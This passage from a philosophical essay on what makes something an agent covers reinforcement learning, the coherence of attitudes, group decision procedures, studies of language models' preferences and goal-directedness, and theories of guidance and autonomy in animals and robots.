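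Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains a common model-free method called Q-learning. Let *Q* be the stored value of the act just taken, *R* the reward that followed, and *Q*′ the stored value of the best act available in the new situation. After each act the program changes *Q* to

*Q* + α(*R* + γ*Q*′ − *Q*),

where α sets how fast it learns and γ how much it discounts later rewards. Suppose that α is 0.5 and γ is 1, so that later rewards count in full.

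A simulated rat starts at a fork. The room on the left has a lever that delivers sugar, worth 1, and the room on the right has a lever that delivers plain chow, worth 0.4. All the stored values start at 0. On the rat's first trip to the left, the value of pressing for sugar rises to 0.5, but the value of going left stays at 0, because pressing had no value yet when the rat entered the room. On the second trip, the value of going left rises to 0.25, although the rat has never received a reward at the fork itself. With enough trips, the values of going left and pressing for sugar both approach 1, while the value of going right approaches 0.4.

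Now the sugar's value drops from 1 to 0, and the rat learns this somewhere else, as Adams and Dickinson's rats did. The model-based program replaces one number, follows the consequences of each turn, and gets 0 for left and 0.4 for right. It goes right the first time. The model-free program has no number for sugar, so there is nothing for it to replace. It has to go left and be disappointed:

| Trip after the change | Stored value of going left | Stored value of pressing for sugar | Model-free choice | Model-based choice |
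|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Left | Right |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | Left | Right |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | Left | Right |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.13 | Left | Right |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.06 | Right | Right |

The two programs behave alike from the fifth trip on, so only their earlier choices can distinguish them. A model-based program that hadn't received the information about the sugar would also go left on its first trip, just as Balleine and Dickinson's rats kept pressing the lever until they had tasted the sugar again.

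Some programs fall in between, including a type that stores how often each act eventually leads to each outcome, but not the steps on the way, and multiplies this by the outcome's current value. It passes the devaluation test as easily as a model-based program. But if someone swaps the contents of the two rooms and shows it only the rooms, it still takes the old turning, because without the intermediate steps it can't work out that left now leads to chow. Passing a single test is therefore weak evidence that a system has a full model.

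There is some evidence for identifying goal-directed action with model-based learning, but less for identifying habit with model-free learning. De Wit and colleagues review studies in which people who relied more on model-based learning also adjusted better to devaluation. Model-free learning was unrelated to performance on the devaluation test in those studies, and in the phone game it was associated with goal-directed behaviour. A model-free program also differs from a stimulus–response habit in the strict sense, because it compares acts by how much reward they have led to, whereas the habit contains no values.

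The chicks fit neither half of the distinction. A model-free program in Hershberger's alley, given the same hundred trials and a little random exploration, ought to learn to walk away from the cup, because walking away is rewarded. Most of the chicks whose whole surroundings moved did worse. Their tendency to approach the cup was less flexible than a habit, which an animal acquires because it works.

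### Which learners are agents

Butlin thinks that model-free learning is enough for the most basic kind of agency. He starts from Dretske's theory that a movement is an action if the system has learned to produce it in response to an inner state, partly because that state correlates with something in the world. In Dretske's example, a rat learns to press a lever when it hears a tone, so its lever press counts as an action.

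Butlin's counterexample to Dretske's conditions is AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. AlexNet learned to answer "panda" when in a state that correlates with pictures of pandas, and it learned this because of the correlation, so by Dretske's conditions it acts. Butlin finds this implausible because AlexNet isn't pursuing anything. It was trained by supervised learning, in which the program gives an answer, receives the correct one, and moves on to another picture that doesn't depend on its answer.

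A reinforcement learner isn't told the right answer, and its actions affect what it faces next. It can learn to pass up a small reward now to reach a place where it can get a bigger one, as the simulated rat learned to value a turning that never gave a reward itself. Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour, and argues that it is what Dretske's account was missing. A system that produces outputs because of what they lead to over a whole stretch of interaction has a goal, even if it stores only the values of acts. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin adds that programs which use a model to search ahead can also do what we may reasonably call acting for reasons.

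By this standard, Adams's overtrained rats were still acting when they pressed for pellets that disgusted them, because they had learned to press through being rewarded for it. Heyes and Dickinson would not explain those presses by a desire. Both views can be right, since "because of what it leads to" may refer to how the rat acquired the behaviour or to what controls it now. But we can't tell from the rat's history alone whether a goal and a representation are producing the current press.

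Dung agrees with Butlin about minimal agency but disagrees about what it takes to act for reasons. He thinks that searching ahead with a model shows a high degree of goal-directedness, but not action for reasons. Otherwise, calculations in our motor system that we can neither notice nor reflect on would count as reasons for which we act. His own sufficient condition for acting for reasons includes the ability to reflect on one's reasons and revise or endorse them. That may be right for acting for reasons in the full human sense, but it would be a strange requirement for minimal agency, since few animals would probably meet it.

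Davoody Beni (2026), in *Agency as a functional kind*, sets a condition closer to Heyes and Dickinson's. He proposes that all agents, natural or artificial, share the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of their actions. They can represent what would happen if they took an action, even one they never take. He calls this ability super-explanatory, meaning that it explains why agents share the other features by which we recognise them. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, likewise require even a minimal agent to act from beliefs and desires, and in a way that its model of the world supports.

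The model-based program has this ability, and the thermostat doesn't. The model-free program is a borderline case. The value it stores for the turning it didn't take is in a sense an estimate of what would have followed, but only of the amount of reward, so the program can't distinguish a turning that leads to sugar from one that leads to equally rewarding cheese. If an estimate of reward alone doesn't count as a model of an outcome, Beni's proposal excludes systems that Butlin accepts.

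Beni's condition has one clear advantage over a test of single acts: it concerns an ability. The overtrained rat hasn't lost the ability to work out what pressing leads to just because it no longer uses it at this lever, any more than the man at his gate has forgotten where the shop is. The rat can therefore remain an agent while pressing out of habit. It is less clear that the condition is necessary. A model-free learner that finds its way to food through a maze, and slowly adjusts when the food moves, does much that the filings and the thermostat can't, and "mere mechanism" seems a poor description of it.

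## How much coherence an agent needs

Whether something is an agent depends partly on how its acts fit together. A rat that presses a lever for pellets that disgust it may still be an agent, since one bad habit leaves the rest of its behaviour intact. But suppose it also ran from water whenever it was thirsty and kept returning to sleep in the spot where a cat had just attacked it. The more such behaviour we saw, the less sense it would make to say that the rat wanted or believed anything.

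Pettit divides the rationality an agent needs into three dimensions. The agent's attitudes (its goals and representations) have to fit the evidence, its actions and one another. For example, a man who sees a "closed" sign on the shop door should stop believing that the shop is open. If he still wants milk and thinks the garage sells it, he should go to the garage. He also shouldn't plan to spend his last two pounds on milk while planning to spend them on the bus home. Pettit calls an agent epistemically rational if it reliably forms its beliefs as it should, and practically rational if it reliably acts on them.

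Pettit's bottle-righting robot needs to do almost nothing to keep its attitudes coherent, because it has only one goal and what it registers about one bottle can hardly contradict what it registers about another. A company that wants both to expand and to pay off its debts has to work much harder to make its attitudes fit together.

### A condition or a standard

Coherence might be part of what agency is, so that a thing is less of an agent the less coherent it is. Or it might only be a standard for judging agents, as sharpness is for knives. In that case a completely incoherent thing could still be an agent, though a very bad one.

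Donald Davidson came closer to treating coherence as part of agency. He argued that we can attribute beliefs and desires to people only if we find them largely rational and consistent. Suppose we say that a woman believes it is raining and wants to stay dry, but she leaves her umbrella at home, hangs out the washing, tells a neighbour it is a fine day and looks astonished when she gets wet. Nothing she does supports the claim that she believes it is raining, even if we add that she is extremely irrational.

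Davidson's argument doesn't establish how much rationality an agent needs. Christopher Cherniak argued in *Minimal Rationality* (1986) that the requirement can't be anything close to perfect rationality. He imagined a computer that checks a set of beliefs for consistency by going through every combination of true and false. Each extra independent belief doubles the number of combinations, so 138 beliefs have 2¹³⁸, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. A computer that checked each combination in the time light takes to cross a proton would still need more than 20 billion years. People have far more than 138 beliefs, so nobody could be an agent if agency required checking all of one's beliefs for consistency.

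Cherniak required only that an agent draw some of the useful conclusions from its beliefs and remove some of the contradictions. He didn't think we could drop the requirement altogether. If a belief need not lead to anything else, we can't use it to predict anything about what people will do.

Pauer-Studer's *A Constitutive Account of Group Agency* discusses a comparison by Christine Korsgaard that fits Cherniak's position well. A shabby house is a bad house but still a house, whereas a heap of materials without a minimal structure of walls and roof isn't a house at all. Similarly, a little coherence may be necessary for being an agent, while any coherence beyond that is a standard for judging an agent better or worse. Cherniak gives no exact minimum, and there may not be one, just as there is no exact number of missing tiles at which a roof stops being a roof.

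It is still puzzling how we can ever describe someone as incoherent. Cherniak's example is Smith, who knows that flames ignite petrol and that a match has a flame, and who doesn't want to die. He strikes a match to see inside a dark petrol tank. If we work out what people believe and want from what they do, it seems we should withdraw part of this description. Perhaps Smith doesn't believe petrol burns, or doesn't mind dying. But if we always did this, nobody could act against their beliefs, because we would treat every apparent failure as our mistake about what they believed.

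We can keep the description if other evidence supports it. For example, Smith refuses to smoke on garage forecourts, and if someone shouts "Petrol!" he snatches the match away. It also helps if we can explain the lapse. Cherniak's explanation is that people can use only a small part of their memory at once, and what Smith knew about petrol wasn't in that part when he struck the match.

Davidson considered a case that forgetting doesn't explain. A man walking in a park finds a branch on the path and throws it into a hedge so nobody trips over it. On his way home he worries that it may be sticking out, so he gets off the tram, goes back and puts it back on the path. He has a reason for each act, but he also thinks, all things considered, that going back isn't worth the trouble. Davidson's solution was to divide the mind into parts, each fairly coherent in itself, so that something in one part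 can cause what happens in another without being a reason for it. This lets us keep attributing beliefs and desires to the man. However, with enough parts we could make any behaviour look coherent, and it would become unclear why we should speak of one agent.

### Goals that undo each other

Shea argues that whether we need a separate coherence condition depends on what we take representations to be. On accounts like Dennett's, a system has goals and beliefs because attributing them makes sense of its behaviour. No set of goals and beliefs makes sense of thoroughly self-defeating behaviour, so anything that qualifies as an agent is already fairly coherent. Biologists assume a similar unity of purpose when they explain an organism's evolved traits by treating it as a rational agent.

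If representations are real inner states, as realists think, a system could have many that don't work together. One state might represent food and drive an animal towards it, while another represents a rival and drives it away, with nothing to settle how much each matters. Shea thinks realists should therefore add coherence to their account of agency. In his view, a system can be more or less of an agent depending on how coherent it is and how sophisticated it is in pursuing its goals.

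Shea gives the example of a buffet. He wants food, but he also wants his friends to think well of him, so he doesn't gorge himself. He could reasonably give either goal more weight. But if he favoured food at one moment and his reputation the next, each choice would undo the one before. A thermostat has too few goals to have this problem. Shea adds that the risk grows as a system's ways of choosing and controlling its behaviour become more complex, which is why people are often incoherent.

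To see what the condition adds, suppose we give Pettit's robot a second job. It spends ten minutes standing bottles upright on the table, then ten minutes laying them on their sides in a rack, and alternates between the two for eight hours, after which the bottles are back where they started. In each ten-minute spell, it registers where the bottles are, and its current goal and its representations jointly produce what it does. If we move a bottle, it adjusts. Within any one spell, it does as well as the original robot on every test we have applied.

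On Shea's view, this robot is less of an agent than the original, because nothing in it weighs one goal against the other. Even a crude rule, such as leaving four bottles on the table and racking the rest, would let it serve both goals. If having the right inner states were enough, the robot would be as much an agent as the original, and perhaps more of one, since it has an extra goal. We could also describe it as two agents taking turns with one body, but while that is reasonable for ten minutes at a time, it doesn't give us an agent that lasts all day.

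Undoing one's own work isn't always incoherent. In the *Odyssey*, Penelope weaves a shroud by day and unpicks it at night, because she has promised to choose a suitor when it is finished. Both activities serve the single goal of delaying that choice. We can test this by asking what she would do if the suitors went home, and presumably she would stop unpicking. The same test applies to the claim that the robot's single goal is to keep the bottles moving. If that is its goal, it should rest while somebody else is moving them. If it doesn't, the claim only redescribes what the robot does.

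### Consistent members, inconsistent group

This problem is especially acute for companies and governments, because their goals and judgements come from many people. Pettit holds that a group agent needs a connected, coherent set of attitudes and a way of updating them as circumstances change, even when its members change too. A group can fail to meet these conditions even if each of its members is consistent.

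His example is a group of three who vote on whether to raise taxes, defence spending and other spending. Assuming they can't borrow, they can raise both kinds of spending only if they also raise taxes.

| | Raise taxes? | Raise defence spending? | Raise other spending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | No | Yes | No, cut it |
| Member B | No | No, cut it | Yes |
| Member C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | Yes | Yes |

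Each member has a consistent set of views. A would cut other spending to pay for defence, B would cut defence to pay for other spending, and C would raise taxes to pay for more of both. But if they vote on each issue separately, the majority decisions are to spend more on both without raising taxes, which is inconsistent. If each member adopted one of these three positions at random, this inconsistency would arise whenever all three differed, which is in 6 of the 27 cases, or 22% of the time.

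The group can't act on all three decisions, because any budget it passes will violate at least one of them. Nor can an outsider use the decisions to predict which budget it will pass. If this kept happening, the group's behaviour would lack what Pettit calls a purposive-representational pattern, in which a system promotes a set of goals according to a set of representations, across actual and possible situations. We would then do better to predict what A, B and C will do individually than to predict what the group will do.

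Changing how the group counts votes doesn't solve the problem by itself. Christian List and Pettit proved that, when the questions are connected like this, no voting rule can meet four conditions at once. As Pauer-Studer explains them, the rule must accept any combination of consistent individual views, always produce a complete and consistent set of group views, and give every member equal weight. It must also settle each question the same way, using only the members' views on that question. List and Pettit think the last condition is the best one to relax.

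One way to relax it is to let the votes on two questions settle the third. But then the result depends on which two questions the group votes on first. If it starts with taxes and defence, it has to cut other spending, which is A's position. If it starts with taxes and other spending, it ends up with B's position, and if it starts with defence and other spending, it ends up with C's.

Pettit prefers a straw-vote procedure. The members take a provisional majority vote on each question and check the result against their earlier decisions. If they find a contradiction, they discuss and vote on which of the conflicting decisions to reconsider, then vote again on that decision. They repeat the process until the contradiction is gone.

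In this case they can't succeed by voting for their own opinions again. A lost the vote on other spending, B lost on defence and C lost on taxes, so each would probably like to reopen a different question. Suppose they agree to reconsider other spending. B and C both wanted to raise it, so at least one of them must now vote to cut it, on the grounds that this is the best policy given the group's other two decisions. The group's decisions are then consistent, but its decision on other spending no longer matches what most members think.

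Some critics object that members can vote insincerely to get the outcome they want, so the group's views may reflect only the most skilful manipulation. That may well happen, and it affects how fair the group is. But the group still needs a consistent set of decisions before it can carry them out, whatever its members' motives.

Pauer-Studer objects instead that Pettit's definition of an agent, which List shares, is too thin for groups. She thinks it treats a group's decision procedure like a robot's program, so that we can judge the procedure only by whether it works. In her view, a group should choose a procedure that suits the kind of group it is. A university department, for example, needs one that produces justified decisions and doesn't merely add up preferences. She concludes that a group must already be an agent before it can judge which procedure is suitable. She also thinks an agent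 in the full sense has to ask whether it has reason to pursue its ends.

Pauer-Studer's argument about what must exist first isn't convincing. The people who found a company are already agents, so they can choose its procedures before it exists, and the company can later use those procedures to revise them. Her requirement that an agent assess its ends would also exclude the frog and the rat. She might accept this, since she denies that the robot literally has beliefs and desires, but the requirement makes hers an account of more than minimal agency.

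Pauer-Studer is more persuasive about how much coherence a group needs, because consistent votes are only part of it. In 1989 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen split into an accounting branch and a consulting branch, which then competed harshly. She says that this made no sense for a firm seeking economic success, and that the dispute had already weakened it before the Enron scandal ruined its reputation. Each branch could still have passed consistent resolutions. The firm was like the robot with two jobs, except that it did both jobs at once.

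### Language models as a test case

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a useful test of the coherence condition because researchers can ask them thousands of questions and compare the answers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two possible outcomes they would prefer, drawing the pairs from a list of 500 that included "You receive a pet parrot". They swapped the order of the options to allow for any bias towards the first.

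They then looked for a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the model values it. Since the models' answers varied, they let these values vary too. If outcome *x* has average value μₓ and variance σₓ², and likewise for *y*, the probability of choosing *x* is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ gives the area under a standard bell curve up to that point. If *x* has an average value of 1, *y* has an average value of 0 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should choose *x* 84% of the time.

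Since some function will fit any fixed set of choices, finding one is weak evidence. Larger models' choices fitted this restricted kind of function better and were rarely circular, which is more informative. Someone with circular preferences, who prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, would pay a little for each swap and end up with what they had at the start. Choosing by coin toss would make a quarter of all triples circular, but the largest models' choices were circular less than 1% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option they had given the highest value more than 60% of the time.

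Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tried a harder test. They took 100 outcomes and had another model write better and worse versions of each, forming a seven-step ladder. One ladder might run from a very deep recession to a very mild one. They compared every step 20 times with each of 30 other statements. A coherent model should choose a better version of an outcome over the same alternative at least as often as it chooses a worse version.

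The models did this all the way up the ladder in 59.5% of cases on average, and the best of the 16 set-ups did so in 80.1%. The ladders weren't confusing, since the models picked the better of two steps 97% of the time when they compared them directly. So a model may prefer the fifth step to the fourth, yet choose the fifth less often than the fourth when each is offered against the same third option.

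The middle-sized version of GPT-5.4 scored higher for coherence than the largest, although Mazeika and colleagues had reported that coherence increases with size. Letting the models reason before answering raised the score from 25% to 58% in the smallest version, from 54% to 74% in the middle one and from 41% to 59% in the largest. But it lowered GLM-4.5's score from 80% to 71%.

These scores are hard to interpret. The test is strict, because one small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure, and seven different choice rates in random order would have only a 1 in 5,040 chance of passing. But a model that makes the same choice at every step also passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score but was the least likely to show a statistically significant trend up or down the ladder, so some of its success may come from not responding to the differences between the steps.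 This is coherent if the alternative is worse than all seven steps, but it tells us little about how the model weighs them.

Ajayi and colleagues expect a coherent system to score close to 100%, but they didn't give people the same test. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky found that some of his student volunteers consistently had circular preferences among gambles, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, and that was no reason to doubt they were agents. If we require only minimal coherence, as Cherniak did, many of these models' stated preferences seem coherent enough. A stronger objection is that most of these results concern which statements a model picks, and a system could rank outcomes consistently without acting to bring any of them about.

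Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, studied what models do when someone gives them a goal. In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two simulated blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy, so it needed several to get a good estimate. Everitt and colleagues first tested how well the model estimated heights when it had nothing else to do, and used this to work out how tall a tower it was capable of building. Its score is

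(*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*\* − *R*₀),

where *R* is the height it achieved, *R*\* is the height it could have achieved by using its abilities fully, and *R*₀ is the height from picking blocks at random. If a random tower is 15 centimetres high on average and a model capable of 17 builds one of 16, it scores 0.5. A model that measures badly but does its best can still score 1.

Most of the models, which dated from spring 2025 or earlier, scored below 1 on at least some tasks, often because they took too few measurements. Encouraging them to try harder helped only somewhat. Combining several skills in one task is itself a skill, and testing each skill separately doesn't measure it, so a score below 1 may not mean that a model pursued the goal half-heartedly.

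More recently, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour. The model had to find its way to a goal square in simple mazes presented as text. Rotating or reflecting a maze did not significantly change its performance. In one version, they added a key but no door for it to open. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs but picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards the key. The model may have had a weak second goal of collecting keys, or just a habit learned from text in which keys are usually worth having. Either way, the key interfered so little with reaching the square that we have no reason to stop attributing that goal to the model.

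Arghal and colleagues also recovered a rough map of the maze from the model's internal activity, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. Judging its moves against this map is a fairer test of coherence, because a wrong turn that follows from a mistaken map is no more incoherent than the man's walk to the closed shop.

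Failures can also differ in how random they are. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models the same tasks repeatedly and split their errors into bias, which stays the same across attempts, and variance, which changes. They measured incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. In all the tasks and leading models they tried, incoherence rose as models spent longer reasoning and acting.

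This is consistent with the finding that reasoning made GPT-5.4's preferences more coherent, because that experiment compared some reasoning with none, while Hägele and colleagues compared longer reasoning with shorter. Harder tasks also tend to take longer, which may explain part of the increase. But random failures are harder to reconcile with a goal than systematic ones, as Pettit's account implies, so the case for treating a model as an agent may be stronger over ten steps than over a thousand.

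## Whether the system's organisation is its own

A system could pass every test so far and still not be an agent, because something outside it might be producing its behaviour. The toy truck avoids the chairs, but the child behind the sofa chooses its goal and steers it. In the early 1980s, two philosophers described similar cases that are harder to judge.

### The puppet and the table

Christopher Peacocke's *Sense and Content* (1983) describes a body that looks human and moves as a person would, but has no brain of its own. A controller on Mars receives what the body's eyes and ears pick up, and works its muscles by radio. (We have to ignore the minutes a signal takes to get there.) The body climbs over a wall if someone builds one in front of it, and goes out for more milk if the milk in the fridge is sour, but it seems wrong to say that the body wants milk.

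In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagines a machine that holds typed conversations. Its programmers have written out every conversation of up to an hour in which the machine's half makes sense. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge replies, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine could converse convincingly without working anything out, and Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster.

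Nobody could build this machine. Suppose that each of the judge's remarks is ten words long and uses a vocabulary of 1,000 words. There are 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, possible remarks, and the machine needs a separate reply for each series of remarks it might receive. By the third remark it needs 10⁹⁰ replies, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of these remarks are gibberish, but even if only one in 10¹⁵ makes sense and the judge types only those, the machine needs more replies than there are atoms by the sixth remark.

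A simpler agent would need a much smaller table, though, so the table's size doesn't settle the question. Suppose Pettit's bottle-righting robot looks after three objects, each of which can be in any of 100 places and can be upright or lying in one of eight directions. Each object then has 900 possible states, which gives at most 900³, or 729 million, arrangements. A phone could store a movement for each arrangement. A robot that looked up its movements could right bottles as well as one that worked them out.

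Pettit denies that either Peacocke's body or Block's machine is an agent. Both behave in a purposive-representational pattern, but not because of their own organisation. The controller on Mars works out what the body should do, and Block's programmers worked out in advance what the machine should say.

Peacocke's body isn't disqualified from being an agent just because its controller is far away. In Dennett's story *Where Am I?* (1978), surgeons keep his brain in a vat and connect it to his body by radio, and he carries on much as before. We could likewise count Peacocke's body and its controller as a single agent if the controller does nothing except control the body. But if the controller is a Martian with a life of its own, it is using the body as the child uses the truck.

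The lookup table is a harder case. Someone who agrees with Dennett could reply that a lookup machine that behaved exactly like an agent in every situation it might meet would count as one. It no longer needs its programmers, who may have died long ago. If surgeons found a lookup table inside a friend's skull, we would be astonished, but we would hardly conclude that she had never wanted anything.

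Realists have a good answer to this. When a man learns that the shop has moved, a single change in him affects which way he walks, when he sets off and what he tells his neighbour. Nothing in the table corresponds to that belief, because it has only a vast number of separate entries, which fit together because the programmers made them fit. Kagan and colleagues would presumably exclude the table too, since they deny that a thermostat is an agent because nothing inside it evaluates alternatives. Whether the table is an agent therefore depends on whether the pattern of behaviour is enough, as Dennett thinks, or whether it must have the right sort of cause.

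### Guidance by the creature

Harry Frankfurt asked what distinguishes the movements a person makes from those that merely happen to her. On the standard theory, the difference lies in their causes. But Donald Davidson described a climber who is holding another man on a rope, wants to be rid of the weight, and knows that letting go would rid him of it. This thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement and would have justified it, but he didn't let go on purpose.

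In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Frankfurt proposed looking at what happens during a movement rather than before it. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* presents his idea as an alternative to causal theories. As Carter explains, Frankfurt calls behaviour purposive if something corrects it when other forces would push it off course. This includes the widening of a pupil as the light fades. But a mechanism inside the person guides her pupil, and a movement is her action only if she guides it herself.

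An agent can guide a movement without doing anything visible. One of Frankfurt's examples is a driver whose car is coasting downhill under gravity alone. He is happy with its speed and direction, so he doesn't use the wheel or pedals, but the car's movement is still under his guidance because he is ready to step in.

Frankfurt thought that the difference between actions and mere movements applied to spiders too. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a spider that walks across a table directly controls the movements of its legs. If a boy ties strings to its legs and pulls them in the same pattern, the spider crosses the table but doesn't control its legs. Spiders lack the higher faculties that people use in deliberate action, so Frankfurt concluded that those faculties can't explain that difference.

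He left it unclear how a creature's guidance of a movement differs from guidance by a mechanism inside it. Perhaps a creature guides a movement when its other goals and perceptions can alter the movement. A woman reaching for a cup will slow down if it looks hot, stop if the baby cries, and use her other hand if the first is full. But her pupil responds to light and to little else, and she can't widen it just because she wants to see into a dark cupboard.

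This works well for people and probably for spiders. It is less helpful for Pettit's robot, which has only one goal and one process serving it, so we can't separate what guides the process from the process itself. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) finds problems in recent theories that build on Frankfurt's, and recommends returning to his claim that actions and mere movements are inherently different. Even if they are, we would still need a way to tell them apart in a robot.

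### What an animal settles

*Animal Agency* (Steward, 2009) describes an agent as something that settles what its body does. An agent must also be able to move at least some of its body, and have some form of subjectivity and simple mental states such as wanting, trying and perceiving. It need not have beliefs in the full human sense. We might explain why a cockerel crosses a farmyard by saying that it saw a dog, wanted shade or was trying to get nearer to the hens, without mentioning a belief.

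Instinct may determine that the cockerel will look for shade, but we suppose that the cockerel itself settles exactly where it goes, at about the time it goes there. Steward takes this to mean that nothing earlier made its movements inevitable. Her later *Replies to Randolph Clarke, John Bishop and Helen Beebee* call her position Agency Incompatibilism, the view that there can be no agents if determinism is true and the past and the laws of nature therefore fix everything that happens.

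Steward also doubts that we can reduce the cockerel's settling to the effects of states inside it. If a desire for shade and a perception of the barn moved its legs, those states seem to have settled the matter and left the cockerel with nothing to do. She thinks the cockerel is a wholly physical animal, without a soul, and that the animal as a whole can control its parts.

The cockerel's settling where it goes may just consist in its desire moving its legs in the right way, in which case the desire is not the rival to the cockerel that this argument takes it to be. Control also requires more than movements that are not inevitable. A robot that used a Geiger counter to choose its route would make such movements, but it would have no more control over them than an ordinary robot has.

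Steward excludes the paramecium, which Burge counts as an agent. She argues that a few simple equations govern its swimming and leave nothing for a paramecium self to do. However, she also rejects the idea that lower-level explanations always replace explanations by agency, since neuroscience would then threaten to exclude cows and people too. The paramecium's equations must therefore count against it because they are so few and simple. This reason is close to Bennett's for excluding the sea creature, and it would apply whether or not determinism is true.

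### Individuality, asymmetry and normativity

Some philosophers make the stronger demand that an agent's goals arise from the system itself. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde set three conditions for agency in *Defining Agency* (2009).

The first proposed condition is individuality, which means that the system must mark itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a workplace only because someone finds it useful to group them. A bacterium, by contrast, makes and repairs its own membrane, so the boundary between it and the water exists whether or not anyone observes it.

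Interactional asymmetry is the condition that the system be the source of its activity. Barandiaran and colleagues considered defining this by who supplies the energy, but a gliding bird is acting even though the wind carries it. They also considered statistical measures of influence, but someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in much the same way for nearly the whole descent. They settled on the idea that an agent sometimes changes the conditions under which it and its surroundings affect each other. Let *S* be the state of the agent, *E* the state of the environment, and *Q* the set of those conditions:

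d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*), given *Q*

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*), given *Q*

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*), where *p* is one of the conditions in *Q*

The equations for *S* and *E* have the same form, so neither side has a special role. The asymmetry comes from the equation for *p*, which holds only at certain times and depends on the agent alone. While the diver stands on the cliff, the ground supports her. When she pushes off, she changes that condition, and gravity pulls her down.

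Their remaining condition, normativity, requires the system to act according to a norm that comes from the system itself and that it can fail to meet. The law of gravity isn't such a norm for a planet, because the planet can't fail to follow it. A bacterium can fail to find food, and this is bad for the bacterium itself, since without food it can't keep rebuilding the organisation that makes it a bacterium.

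Barandiaran and colleagues apply these conditions to several cases, including the kitten, the tremor and the bacterium in the table below. The verdict on Pettit's robot follows from their remark that people usually call robots agents because their parts hold together mechanically and the whole robot does something a designer or observer finds useful.

| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agency? |
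|---|---|---|---|---|
| A kitten whose mother warms it | Yes | No, the mother does the warming | Yes, the kitten needs to stay warm | No |
| A person's Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No, the tremor serves no norm of hers | No |
| A bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pettit's robot righting bottles | No, others decide what counts as part of it | Partly, since its own motors move it | No, upright bottles matter only to others | No |

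One argument for the individuality condition, which requires an agent to be an individual independently of any observer, is a regress. If a system is an individual only because an observer treats it as one, the observer must be an individual too, and if the observer's individuality depends on another observer, the explanation never ends. This shows that some things must be individuals independently of observers, but not that every agent must be one of them. A robot whose boundary we drew could therefore still be an agent.

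Another worry is that agents often do things that are bad for their survival. A hunger striker is plainly an agent while she refuses food. Barandiaran and colleagues can count her as one because they allow acquired norms that sustain a psychological or cultural way of life instead of a body. But allowing such norms also makes it easier for other systems to qualify. A company, for example, replaces the staff who leave, earns the money it needs to continue, and can go bankrupt. Its legal identity depends on other people recognising it, but the hunger striker's identity as a campaigner also depends on recognition to some extent.

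### Designed and evolved goals

The robot got its goal from an engineer, and the frog got its need for air from natural selection. Neither chose its goal, so it isn't obvious why the robot's should count for less. One answer is that the robot merely serves the engineer's purpose, whereas natural selection has no purposes for a frog to serve. But a child has goals of its own even if its parents had it in order to have an heir.

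An engineer also differs from Peacocke's controller in that her wishes no longer determine what the machine does once it is running, as with Rosenblueth and Wiener's weapon. If the controller changes its mind about the milk, the body turns round at once, whereas the robot goes on righting the bottles even if the engineer changes her mind about them.

On the autonomy account, where a goal came from matters less than what sustains it now. Suppose chemists built a perfect copy of *E. coli* from bottled ingredients. The copy would have a designer, but it would also make its own membrane and starve without food, so it should count as an agent as much as the original. Now suppose that, instead of designing a program for the robot, someone copied programs with random changes and kept whichever righted the most bottles. Selection would then have produced the robot's goal, but achieving it would still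 make no difference to the robot. Barandiaran and colleagues write that their definition isn't restricted to living things.

This account reasonably explains why food matters to a bacterium in a way that upright bottles don't matter to a robot. It is less clear that a system can pursue only what matters to it in this way. If the robot had a battery that charged only when the bottles were upright, achieving its goal would help keep it running, but it would right bottles exactly as before. The battery might give the robot a stake in the outcome, but it seems odd that it would also turn a mere mechanism into an agent.

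### Whether biology needs agents

Some biologists think even the bacterium's agency is an illusion, or at best a useless idea. In *Biological agency* (*Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, 2025), DiFrisco and Gawne argue that research gains nothing from treating all organisms as agents. In their view, natural selection explains why organisms seem to pursue goals, and feedback mechanisms explain how.

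Their example is wound healing. If we say that a wound heals because the organism pursues the goal of healing, we cannot detect that goal apart from the healing itself, or predict when healing will fail. If we instead explain healing by the signals between cells, we can measure those signals and interfere with them. They also argue that nobody could test whether an organism as a whole causes something, because any experiment on the whole also changes its parts.

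DiFrisco and Gawne think that persistence and plasticity don't show that a system has a goal, since animals tend towards death from many starting points and nobody thinks that death is their goal. They also reject the idea that bacteria must have a little agency because human agency evolved gradually. Flight also evolved gradually, but saying that the wingless ancestors of birds could fly to a lesser degree would explain nothing. DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine (2026) that agency is a psychological concept, and that extending it to all living things risks attributing a hidden self-awareness to them.

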